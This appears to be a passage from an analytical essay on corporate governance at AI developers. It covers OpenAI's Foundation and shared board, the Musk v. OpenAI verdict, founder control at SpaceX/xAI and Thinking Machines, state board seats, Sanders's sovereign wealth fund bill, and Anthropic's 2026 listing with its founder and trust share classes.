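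Critics argue that this arrangement leaves people overseeing themselves. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim is too strong, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, although it could not make the decision last. Kolter's later testimony about delayed models is also evidence against Weissman's claim.

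Not For Private Gain argues that a director of both organisations has two sets of duties, one to the mission and the public and another that includes duties to stockholders. If most of the shared directors came to think mainly as directors of a business, the power to replace them would not benefit the public and would mostly protect the directors from large investors such as Microsoft. The Financial Times had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by Musk.

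OpenAI replies that a shared board keeps the mission and commercial success moving forward together and avoids "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, because directors who attend the meetings of the business know what it is planning. A separate board would have to rely on what managers chose to tell it, a problem that Anthropic's trustees face. The overlap also isn't new, since the nonprofit's directors controlled both organisations under the old structure.

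The reply works best when the two organisations want the same thing. The Foundation needs its power to replace the directors of the business when the two disagree, but the people who would have to use that power would be replacing themselves. California's memorandum requires annual training on their separate duties, which seems unlikely to solve this problem. The compliance officer of the business and outside lawyers provide the training.

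The Foundation's financial interests add to the problem. Its stake already makes it expensive to slow the business down, and its warrant pays only if the business grows very fast. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that these incentives could bias even the safety committee towards releasing models quickly.

A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed California's memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf, which suggests that the two organisations work closely together.

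### Musk v. OpenAI

In his lawsuit, Musk asked the court to reverse the reorganisation and remove Altman and Brockman from their roles, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused the two men of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion. If the court had removed Altman, a judge acting on a former donor's request would have overruled the Foundation's choice of who should lead the business.

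The trial in Oakland lasted about three weeks. On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

The verdict decided very little about control of OpenAI. The jury found that Musk had filed both his claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. It therefore never decided whether Microsoft had helped with a breach, or whether Musk's own conduct should defeat his case, as OpenAI argued. On the verdict form, jurors answered only the questions about the filing deadline (The Decoder, 2026).

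So no court has ruled on whether OpenAI's founders broke a promise to run it as a charity, or whether the Foundation's present control satisfies its charitable purpose. Delaware's Supreme Court had also relied on a time limit that January when it decided the Moelis case, another closely watched dispute over who may control a board, and it too left the main question unanswered.

The attorneys general keep their own powers. Musk's delay in suing doesn't stop them from enforcing terms that OpenAI accepted in 2025, and California's memorandum doesn't determine anyone's rights in other litigation.

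Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the deadline for suing was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Even a successful appeal would probably lead to more proceedings over the original claims before any court changed who controls OpenAI.

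### The planned stock market listing

The verdict removed one obstacle to selling OpenAI's shares to the public. In August 2026 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

OpenAI's existing terms do not end the Foundation's rights when the business goes public. The Class N stock keeps its votes for as long as the Foundation holds it, and OpenAI Group can't weaken those votes through its charter without the Foundation's written approval. Bonta's office would also still receive its 21 days' notice. In September 2026, however, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers over the board and the safety committee's contract would survive a listing.

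The Foundation's consent is the weak point in these protections. Banks and new investors might ask it to accept narrower rights in return for a higher share price, which would also raise the value of its own stake. Nine of the eleven people who would decide are also directors of the business raising the money. The attorneys general could object, as they did to the 2024 plan, but they would have three weeks to examine a proposal that OpenAI might have spent months preparing.

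If the Foundation keeps its votes, OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company under stock exchange rules, which exempt such companies from needing a majority of independent directors. The attorneys general's terms would still require one.

A listing would also make it harder for other stockholders to assemble the two thirds needed to remove a director, since thousands of funds and individuals would hold shares. Stockholders could sue more easily over how the directors balance profit and mission, because they would need a much smaller holding. On a decision about safety or security, though, the directors could answer that the charter forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests at all.

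## What other AI developers did, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual in letting a foundation or a trust choose most of the board. Stockholders elect every director at Meta and at SpaceX, which owns xAI, and at each company a founder holds most of the votes. Alphabet controls Google DeepMind through ownership. Private companies don't have to publish the agreements that set who appoints their directors, so several entries in the table are unknown.

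| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the board | Non-investor seat | Date of board information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Listed Texas corporation | Class B holders elect a majority, all common stockholders the rest | None | June 2026 |
| Meta | Listed corporation | Stockholders, with about 60% of votes held by Mark Zuckerberg | None known | May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet | Alphabet | None known | 2021 |
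| Thinking Machines | Private company | Unknown | Unknown | May 2025 |
| ByteDance's main Chinese unit | Chinese subsidiary | Its owners, including a state investor | One of three, for the state | August 2021 |
| Mistral | French SAS | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| Aleph Alpha | German GmbH | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| Cohere | Canadian company | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| Safe Superintelligence | American company | Unknown | Unknown | – |
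| Mozilla.ai | Company founded by Mozilla | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| DeepSeek | Chinese company | Unknown | Unknown | – |

Mozilla.ai may be the closest parallel to OpenAI, because the nonprofit group behind the Firefox browser founded it in 2023. A nonprofit that owns all of a company's shares can normally choose its whole board, but any outside investors in Mozilla.ai may have negotiated seats.

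Ethics policies are much more common than outside seats. Cousins (2026), in *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*, names Microsoft, IBM and Google among the companies with formal policies. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, a professional body that Cousins cites, considers Google's system serious but ultimately subject to the company's commercial priorities. Such a policy may well delay a product, but managers can usually rewrite it, and they answer to directors whom the stockholders chose.

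### Founder control at SpaceX

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, bought the social network X in March 2025. The rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so control of xAI now depends on who chooses SpaceX's directors. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026.

SpaceX has two classes of common stock. Class A, which it sold to the public, carries one vote per share, and Class B carries ten. Under the charter described in SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a later version of the prospectus, Class B holders vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up. The board was to have eight members, so Class B elects five and both classes together elect the other three. Musk was to hold about 91.6% of Class B and 82.4% of all the votes after the listing, enough to fill all eight seats.

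With that many votes, Musk doesn't yet need the separate Class B election. If he lost his overall majority because he sold shares or SpaceX issued many new ones, he would still choose most of the directors as long as he held most of the Class B stock. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which speaks for pension funds and other large investors, objected to this arrangement before the listing. In its letter to SpaceX, CII (2026) noted that the right lasts as long as any Class B share exists.

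Anthropic's Class T stock and OpenAI's Class N stock each let the holder choose most of the board, regardless of how much of the company the holder owns. Anthropic and OpenAI gave this power to bodies that are supposed to oversee their chief executives, while SpaceX gave it to its chief executive.

SpaceX's charter also says that only a majority of the Class B stock, voting separately, can remove Musk from the board or from his leadership positions, and he holds more than nine tenths of those votes. At other founder-controlled companies, the board usually keeps the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. OpenAI's directors used that power in 2023, though the dismissal lasted only five days.

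The board classed five of the eight directors as independent under the stock exchange's rules. Those rules mainly concern a director's ties to the company, so a director can count as independent even if Musk alone elected them. One of the five, Ira Ehrenpreis, also sits on the board of Tesla, which Musk runs. Another, Donald Harrison, is a senior executive at Google, one of xAI's competitors.

Days after the listing, SpaceX added Roelof Botha to its board, an investor who had been PayPal's finance chief when Musk ran it, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026). If nobody left, the board grew to nine, and Class B still elects five. Adding directors can't remove Class B's majority, because Class B elects 51% of the board, rounded up.

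Other stockholders would also find it hard to sue. SpaceX's bylaws require anyone suing on the company's behalf to hold at least 3% of its shares, alone or as a group. The company was worth more than $2 trillion soon after it listed, so a 3% stake would cost about $60 billion.

Musk has argued for less control at Tesla. In early 2024 he wrote that he wanted about 25% of its votes, "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can’t be overturned", according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). Zuckerberg holds about 13% of Meta's shares and 60% of its votes, according to the same article.

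Like directors chosen by a trust, a founder with this much power can put safety ahead of profit without asking investors. But if the founder prefers speed to safety, nobody else can replace the board.

### A founder who can outvote the board

Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati started after leaving OpenAI, reportedly chose a more direct form of control. According to Fortune (2025), Murati's vote on the board would outweigh those of all the other directors combined, which Delaware law would allow. Okike, an investor, told Fortune that such terms are rare because they leave the other directors with no real role in major decisions, such as when to sell the company.

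Murati could outvote all the other directors even if a trust elected them all. An outside seat would therefore be of little use except for asking questions and seeing the company's papers.

Shares held by Thinking Machines' founding team reportedly carry 100 times as many votes as standard shares. If every other share has one vote, the team could hold just 1% of the stock and still win an ordinary stockholder election, with 100 of every 199 votes. Thinking Machines declined to comment.

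### xAI's brief time as a benefit corporation

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. The company's stated aim was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder, Nevada law required an outsider to assess xAI's progress every year and required the company to publish a report.

None of this changed who chose the directors. Under Nevada's *NRS 78B.090*, ordinary corporation law still applies to a benefit corporation wherever the two sets of rules don't conflict. More generally, *AI Governance*, an essay by investors at Variant, explains that shareholders of a public benefit corporation elect its board as they would at any other company.

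Shareholders can also end a company's benefit corporation status. In Nevada, they do so by voting to delete one statement from the company's articles, under *NRS 78B.120* (2019). The deletion needs at least two thirds of the votes, according to the Nevada Revised Statutes (2026). Variant notes that public benefit corporations in general can drop their status by a simple majority. Customers, employees and the public have no vote, although the status exists partly for their benefit.

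xAI gave up its status in May 2024, during Musk's legal fight with OpenAI over whether it had abandoned its charitable mission. The public learned of the change the following year, when CNBC found it in state records, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports. OpenAI's business couldn't do the same by a stockholder vote alone, because it needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public benefit. That protection comes from the Foundation's special rights, and xAI had no comparable body.

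### Employee seats at European developers

European law probably gives employees few board seats at European AI developers, mostly because of their legal forms. Mistral is a simplified joint-stock company (SAS), so the French rules on employee directors don't apply to it however many people it hires. The rules could apply if Mistral changed its legal form, which it would have to do to list its shares.

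Aleph Alpha, a GmbH, must give employees seats on a supervisory board once it has more than 500 employees in Germany. British law doesn't require employee directors, so Google DeepMind's London staff have no right to board seats. Mistral and Aleph Alpha could offer seats voluntarily, but it is unclear whether either has.

France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, has also invested in Mistral. An investment doesn't by itself give the state a board seat, and the terms of this one are not public.

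### The Chinese state's director at ByteDance

The best-documented government board seat at a company that now develops AI is at ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the chatbot Doubao. The seat comes from a policy that China's leader, Xi Jinping, encouraged in 2013. Under it, a government fund buys a small stake in a media company or its subsidiary and gets some control through "special management shares". Sayari (2026), a corporate data supplier, thinks the aim was to let these companies attract private and foreign money while the government kept some influence.

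On April 30, 2021, ByteDance's main Chinese unit sold 1% of itself to a company owned by three state bodies: a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet; the state broadcaster; and the investment arm of Beijing's city government. The deal let the buyer appoint one of the unit's three directors, and the buyer chose Wu Shugang, according to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021). The South China Morning Post describes Wu as a government official.

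The state bodies paid 2 million yuan, about $309,000, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That price valued the whole unit at only about $31 million, although the unit was responsible for some of China's most popular apps. The payment looks like a formality that made the state a shareholder.

The same fund had already made a similar deal at Weibo, a Chinese social network. Yang and Goh (2021) found that a state company had bought 1% of a Weibo unit in April 2020, with the right to appoint one of its three directors.

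The right to fill a third of the board seats with 1% of the shares is far more than an ordinary investor could expect, and a government in the European Union would have trouble defending it in court. But the other two directors can outvote the state's appointee. The seat is probably most useful as a source of information, because the regulator can learn of the company's plans early enough to stop them with its ordinary powers. ByteDance's managers also know that when they argue with this director, they are arguing with a representative of their regulator.

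The seat covers only the Chinese subsidiary. Euronews (2021) reported that the deal gave the government no stake in TikTok, because of how ByteDance is organised.

### The US Steel share as an American precedent

When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel for nearly $15 billion in June 2025, the American government required a golden share as a condition of its approval. The share lets the government appoint and remove one independent director and block certain decisions, such as cuts to promised investment. Such shares are rare in the United States, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

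Donald Trump holds these powers himself while he is president. They then pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to MarketBeat's *Trump gets 'golden share' power in US Steel buyout*. *US Steel appoints three American board directors after Nippon deal* reports that the company had seven directors that July. A government director's single vote would therefore rarely decide anything, so the vetoes matter more.

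In his *Letter of November 20, 2025*, Trump appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, to the seat on US Steel's board. The appointment lasts as long as Shapiro works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. Shapiro may be independent of US Steel, but he depends on the administration for both his job and his seat. That could make it hard for him to disagree with the president about what is good for the company.

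The government could demand this share because it could have blocked the takeover. An AI developer that needed federal permission for a sale might face a similar demand. Cousins recounts a 2026 Financial Times report that Sam Altman was discussing a different arrangement with Trump, in which the government would take 5% of OpenAI.

A 5% government stake in OpenAI would not by itself bring a board seat, because the OpenAI Foundation elects every director through its special stock. A golden share with the right to appoint a director would require the Foundation to give up its sole right to appoint the board, and California's attorney general would then be entitled to 21 days' notice. The government could avoid both obstacles by settling for a board observer or by asking the Foundation to appoint a director the government favored.

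### Sanders's plan for public directors

In a June 2026 video, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a public fund to own half of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the plan included "equal board seats". The bill he introduced on June 18, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require the fund's managers to place as many representatives on each board as the fund's shares allow, but it doesn't set a number.

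The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI models, data centres, computing hardware or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue enough new stock for the fund to own half of every class. A company with 100 shares, for instance, would give the fund another 100.

If xAI became a separate company with SpaceX's owners and voting rules, the fund would hold 50% of its Class B stock, just short of a majority. Musk's share would fall from 91.6% to 45.8%, and other holders would have 4.2%. In an election where the candidates with the most votes win, the fund could fill the Class B seats unless every other holder voted with Musk, which would produce a tie.

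The bill could also weaken the bodies that already choose directors on public-interest grounds. It applies to every class of stock and overrides any charter rule that requires approval for new shares. Anthropic would apparently have to give the fund half of its Class T stock, and OpenAI half of its Class N stock. Anthropic's trust could then not elect its four directors if the fund opposed them. The bill has no exception for shares held by trusts or charities, and its drafters may not have considered such shares.

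Another clause would bar an AI company from sharing a director or officer with any organisation that isn't an AI company. Read literally, it would force the nine people who sit on both of OpenAI's boards to leave one of them, which is more separation than the attorneys general required. It would also stop Vas Narasimhan from serving on Anthropic's board while running Novartis.

A commission of seven would manage the fund and choose its representatives. The president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists written by the Senate majority leader and three from lists written by the Speaker of the House. If one party led both chambers, its leaders would write all the lists, but no more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. Commissioners could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving the commission. A similar rule for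 Anthropic's trustees would have prevented Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from moving straight from the trust to a job at the company.

The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill would protect them from lawsuits when they put these goals ahead of the company's financial interests, a protection that ordinary Delaware directors don't have.

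The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, objects that one agency would have representatives with the same goals on the boards of competing companies. American competition law generally forbids one person to serve as a director of two competitors, because shared directors make collusion easier. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating the companies' competitive conduct, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce that ban. The problem is real, although some coordination might be useful if it led all the developers to delay a dangerous kind of model.

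Sanders cites industry support for a public fund, but the OpenAI proposal quoted in the bill was to give citizens "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", which a fund could do without choosing any directors. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged the bill unlikely to become law under the Republicans.

Employees would not elect anyone under this plan. One of the seven commissioners would represent labour, but politicians would choose that person, who could not sit on a company's board. The older bills from Elizabeth Warren and Tammy Baldwin would give employees more power at the companies they cover. On a board of nine, employees would elect four directors under Warren's bill and three under Baldwin's.

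## Anthropic's stock market listing, 2026

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it kept the trust that elects four of its seven directors. It also gave its seven founders a majority of the votes on almost everything else stockholders decide. The founders had no extra votes before the listing, so it changed the balance of power between them and the trust.

Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June and published its registration statement on October 26. It priced the shares at $83 on November 18, above its range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day, according to *Anthropic IPO*, a buyer's guide from the website Financer. When the public offering closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that it totaled 1.127 billion shares. At $83 each, they were worth about $94 billion.

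To list its stock, Anthropic also had to publish contracts it had kept private. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counted 33 exhibits to the registration statement, including a founder agreement and the trust agreement, which Zach Stein-Perlman had asked for in 2024.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic, which describes its governance as "novel", has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one. Two classes carry a claim on the company's profits, and the other three carry only voting rights. In the table, "general vote" means voting on matters that go to stockholders as a whole, such as a merger or the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

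| Class | Who holds it | General vote | Role in choosing directors | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other stockholders | 49.9% in total, one vote per share | Votes on three seats | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires one | None | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | None | Elects four directors | None |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% | Decides three seats | None |
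| E | Employees other than the founders | None, but votes on certain limited matters | None known | None |

A pension fund that bought 10% of the Class A stock would have 4.99% of the general vote (10% of 49.9%) and no vote on the trust's four seats. The founders could outvote even a buyer who held every Class A share, by 50.1% to 49.9%.

Class N stock has the same financial rights as Class A, but its holders can vote only where the law requires it, for example on some charter amendments that would worsen their class's rights. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that Amazon held 14.6% of the company's stock after the listing and Google 13.4%, all of it apparently Class N. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Class N privately when the offering closed.

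If one of these partners sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain votes. Class A holders would still have 49.9% of the vote between them, so each existing Class A share would carry slightly less weight. The pension fund's 4.99% would shrink every time Amazon sold stock on the market, but the founders and the trust would be unaffected.

### How one share carries half the votes

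The number of votes attached to the founders' Class F share adjusts so that the share always carries 50.1% of the general vote. If the Class A holders have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issues another billion Class A shares, the Class F share gains roughly a billion votes too. Issuing shares to other people therefore doesn't reduce the founders' share of the vote, as it would if they held ordinary high-vote stock, such as the ten-vote shares at SpaceX.

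The founders' majority is also larger in practice, because many small investors never vote. If Class A holders cast 80% of their votes, the founders would have about 56% of the votes cast, not counting the Class A shares they own.

The founders could not have gained this much voting power with one vote per share. They had split their stake fairly evenly among seven people, so each had a modest holding, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares. Each holding would be worth some $20 billion at the offer price, but all seven together came to about a tenth of the company.

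In September Anthropic was asking its stockholders to approve the new structure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave its three founders a special class of shares whose votes also adjust to keep the founders' total just under half. The trust's Class T share resembles an older arrangement at the New York Times, where a family trust holds most of a class of stock that elects about 70% of the directors. That trust serves the family, though, whose wealth depends partly on the newspaper.

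Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stock in the company. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. The remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million at the offer price, or about 0.03% of Anthropic. That founder would begin to resemble a trustee, with power over the company but much less to gain from its profits. This is one of the better arguments for letting the founders keep control, although people can want their company to win for reasons other than money.

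Giving stock to charity doesn't necessarily disperse voting power either. Two of the exhibits Rijo describes are irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vote the shares held by two charities.

### Who fills the seven seats

The trust still elects four directors. Before the listing, common stockholders elected two of the other three and preferred stockholders elected one. The general stockholder vote now decides all three seats, so the founders can fill them, and investors no longer have a seat of their own. Dario Amodei's sister Daniela chairs the board.

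The registration statement provides for directors chosen by the trust to be a majority of the authorised board. Adding seats for other people, a common way to get around a right to appoint directors, should therefore not put the trust's directors in a minority.

According to Zinner, filling one of the trust's four seats requires another approval besides the trust's own vote. The trust has a majority of exactly one, so if that seat were empty, its three directors would face three chosen by the founders. Before the listing, the chief executive could usually break a tie.

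Whoever gives the extra approval could therefore withhold it to delay the trust's majority, but couldn't fill the seat with their own candidate. The condition would barely restrict the trust if the approval had to come from its other directors. If it had to come from the founders, they would have a say over the appointment that turns the trust's directors from a large minority into a majority.

The board and then the stockholders must approve any merger or charter amendment. The trust's directors control the board's vote if they hold all four seats and vote together, and the founders control the stockholders' vote. Either group can therefore block a sale of Anthropic, even if nearly every other stockholder wants to accept the offer.

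The trust has no comparable role in running the business. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the registration statement expressly denies the trust and its trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If trustees think a model is too dangerous to release, they can act only by giving advice and choosing directors.

### When the founders disagree or leave

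The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company whose members are the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of the members decides how the share votes. While all seven remain, any four can outvote every other stockholder, including the other three founders. The Amodeis would need two other members to agree with them. Anthropic's founders therefore have at least some check on one another, whereas Elon Musk doesn't need anybody else's agreement at SpaceX.

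If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes are generally split in proportion to the Class A vote. For example, one founder might leave and the other six split three to three over a merger. If Class A holders support the merger by 60% to 40%, the founders' 50.1% divides in the same proportion, into about 30.1 and 20 percentage points. The combined total is then also 60% to 40%, so the investors decide the outcome. This gives founders who want to keep the decision for themselves a good reason to compromise.

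The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days. This minimum is low because two founders are a majority of three, so two people could control 50.1% of the general vote at one of the most valuable companies in the world. A founder who wanted to keep that power might also have reason to persuade a tired colleague to stay.

Once the Class F share is gone, which could be decades away, Class A holders elect directors to the three general seats in the ordinary way. The trust keeps its four seats because its share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the founders largely to run Anthropic until the Class F share is gone, and the trust to run it afterwards.

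### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, a supermajority of stockholders, reportedly 85% by then, could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues explained that the threshold was meant to rise as people gained experience with the arrangement and as more powerful technology increased the need for a firm commitment.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that the law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Reiter considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, mainly because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust, while OpenAI's investors have no such way to remove the Foundation. This power gives investors some protection against trustees who, with no money in the company, might damage it badly and leave everyone else with the losses.

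The listing appears to have changed who holds the power to appoint directors. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. His ten-point summary gives no percentages. The employees' role is still important, because with their support the founders would not have to win over the public investors.

That could be much easier than under the old threshold. If Anthropic had applied the 85% rule to the new general vote, the founders would have started with 50.1% and needed another 34.9 percentage points from Class A, or 70% of its votes. With a 75% threshold, they would have needed half. Their own Class A shares would have supplied some of those votes, but they would still have had to convince many other shareholders, some of whom might have bought the stock because of the trust.

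Under such a rule, public investors could not remove the trust by themselves, since together they hold 49.9% of the votes. If the present override also requires the founders' agreement, investors have lost the safeguard that Fried and Reiter valued. They could still ask the founders to use the override, but the founders might be happy with a trust that costs investors money.

### What the employees' vote is worth

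Anthropic created Class E stock for its employees and excluded the founders from holding it. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described it as a tie-breaking vote on some corporate matters. The stock has no monetary value, and employees lose it if they leave to work for a competitor, as Rijo found in the exhibits. Excluding the founders makes sense if employees are supposed to consent separately, because the founders would otherwise vote on both sides.

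This is very different from the employee seats that German or Danish law requires. Anthropic's employees can't choose a director, see the board's papers or question managers at its meetings. If Mowshowitz is right, though, they can influence whether another body keeps its power to choose directors. They would vote very rarely, but their votes could decide the result, whereas a German employee representative votes on many small matters and usually loses the contested ones.

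How well that protects the trust depends on what the dispute is about. Suppose the founders wanted to abolish the trust to release a model that Anthropic's own tests had shown to be dangerous. Many employees would know about the tests, and some joined the company because of its concern for safety, so they might well refuse. Outside stockholders would know much less and would probably have more to gain from the release.

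If the directors appointed by the trust dismissed Dario Amodei, employees might have to choose between a chief executive they like and directors most of them have never met, while worrying about the dispute's effect on the value of their shares. OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023, but they had to threaten to leave to get their way. If Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust, a similar coalition could win there without threatening to leave.

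Because the founders are also the employees' bosses, whether employees could vote anonymously and how much time they had to hear the trustees' side could matter as much as the percentage required. If Anthropic's trustees ever had to ask employees to protect them, they would need to explain themselves quickly and much better than OpenAI's directors did.

### Controlled-company status and the risks for investors

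Nasdaq treats a company as controlled if one person, group or company has more than half of the votes for electing directors. Anthropic considers itself a controlled company. The founders have 50.1% of the general vote, just above the threshold, and the trust separately elects most of the board.

A controlled company must have an independent audit committee, but it doesn't need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees to set executives' pay and nominate directors. The founders could therefore fill their three seats with executives. The exemption matters less if the trust continues to choose outsiders for all four of its seats, since four of the seven directors would then be independent anyway. If the trust leaves a seat empty, as it did for months in 2026, only three of six directors would be outsiders, and under the exemption Anthropic would not have to restore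 an independent majority.

Under Delaware law, the founders' company probably now counts as a controlling stockholder alongside the trust, because it holds a majority of the general vote. Deals between Anthropic and its founders, such as those over pay, would be easier to challenge unless disinterested directors or stockholders had approved them. The directors chosen by the trust are the obvious people to give that approval.

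Anthropic warns investors in its registration statement that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes or the election of directors, Lichtenberg reports. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, directors whom these shareholders can't remove may also lawfully choose lower profits for the company.

Mowshowitz thinks the document is less frank about how far that might go. In his view, Anthropic tried to present itself as much like a normal company as possible, and played down the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, investors who bought shares based on that description would be more surprised, and probably angrier, if the directors later gave up billions of dollars in revenue to delay a model.

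Buyers accepted the terms, since the shares sold for more than Anthropic had first asked. They are also used to weak voting rights. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders can usually demand unequal votes only when investors are already eager to buy, so this gap doesn't show that unequal votes make a company better.

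The listing gave Class A holders one kind of power by greatly reducing the stake they need to sue over how the directors balance profit and mission. The lower threshold for listed companies is $2 million worth of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price, which thousands of investors could meet. Some might object that the directors cared too much about safety, others too little.

### Partners without votes

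Anthropic's largest partners have given up votes, but they have other ways to influence the company. Several of the companies that bought Class N stock sell Anthropic chips and computing capacity, and some also finance those purchases. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion in the coming years, nearly all on computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to Zinner.

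The contracts set conditions on that money. Part of AMD's investment depends on the delivery and installation of its chips, and Rijo reports that Google can tie some of its funding to Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the published version. If the board delayed a profitable model for safety reasons, Anthropic could miss such a target and lose access to funding when its revenue was already lower. This could put pressure on the directors even if no supplier voted or complained.

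Zinner notes that there is no evidence of any supplier using its contracts to influence Anthropic. The listing also made the company less dependent on its suppliers for a while, since it expected to keep about $117 billion after fees. Google and AMD paid $12.5 billion of that in place of financing they had already promised, so Anthropic no longer has to meet conditions to get that money. OpenAI had no similar reserve in November 2023, when it depended on Microsoft.

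### Protectors of the trust, or its overseers?

One explanation for the founders' votes is that they protect the company's mission from the stock market. The founders wanted the votes partly to insulate themselves from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. At Danone, pressure from activist funds led to the dismissal of the chief executive who had championed its mission. No fund could force such a dismissal at Anthropic, even with the support of every other investor, because the founders would still fill the three general seats and the trust the other four.

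But the trust already had most of this protection. Public investors can't vote on its four seats, with or without the founders' special votes, and they can't start a merger or a charter amendment, because the board has to act first. The only serious threat from the market was the old override, and investors would have found it very hard to assemble the required 85% of the votes once thousands of funds and individuals held the shares. The Class F share protects the founders much more than the trust, because the founders now control the three general seats, which were much more exposed.

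Anthropic could have kept activists out just as effectively by giving the trust the share with 50.1% of the general vote. It gave the share to the founders instead, which suggests that they didn't want to hand over that much control. They may have had good reasons. Four or five trustees who choose their own successors could make serious mistakes, and it would be reckless to leave nobody able to correct them. Letting two groups block each other is safer in that respect than giving either one full control.

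Still, the people best placed to correct the trustees are now the people the trust's directors are supposed to supervise. Dario Amodei runs the company and his sister chairs the board. With two more founders they can decide the general vote, and if Mowshowitz's reading of the override is right, the founders and employees together can take away the trust's powers. Trustees who wanted to replace either Amodei would have to consider that first, and might decide to advise privately instead. Outsiders would then see the same quiet record they have seen since 2023.

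The second explanation, that the founders in effect oversee the trust, therefore seems closer to the truth as long as enough of them stay. It isn't the whole truth, because the founders apparently can't overrule the trust without the employees. The trust will probably have the most power over management once the founders who created it no longer run the company. It could then dismiss a chief executive who was hired from outside and had no special share, and investors could fill only three board seats.

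## The dispute over directors whom investors cannot remove

Since Anthropic's listing, its public investors apparently can't remove the trust's directors on their own. In May 2026, six months before the listing, Fried and Reiter argued that such directors endanger both the investors and the cause the directors are supposed to serve. Other critics think such directors are too weak to do much.

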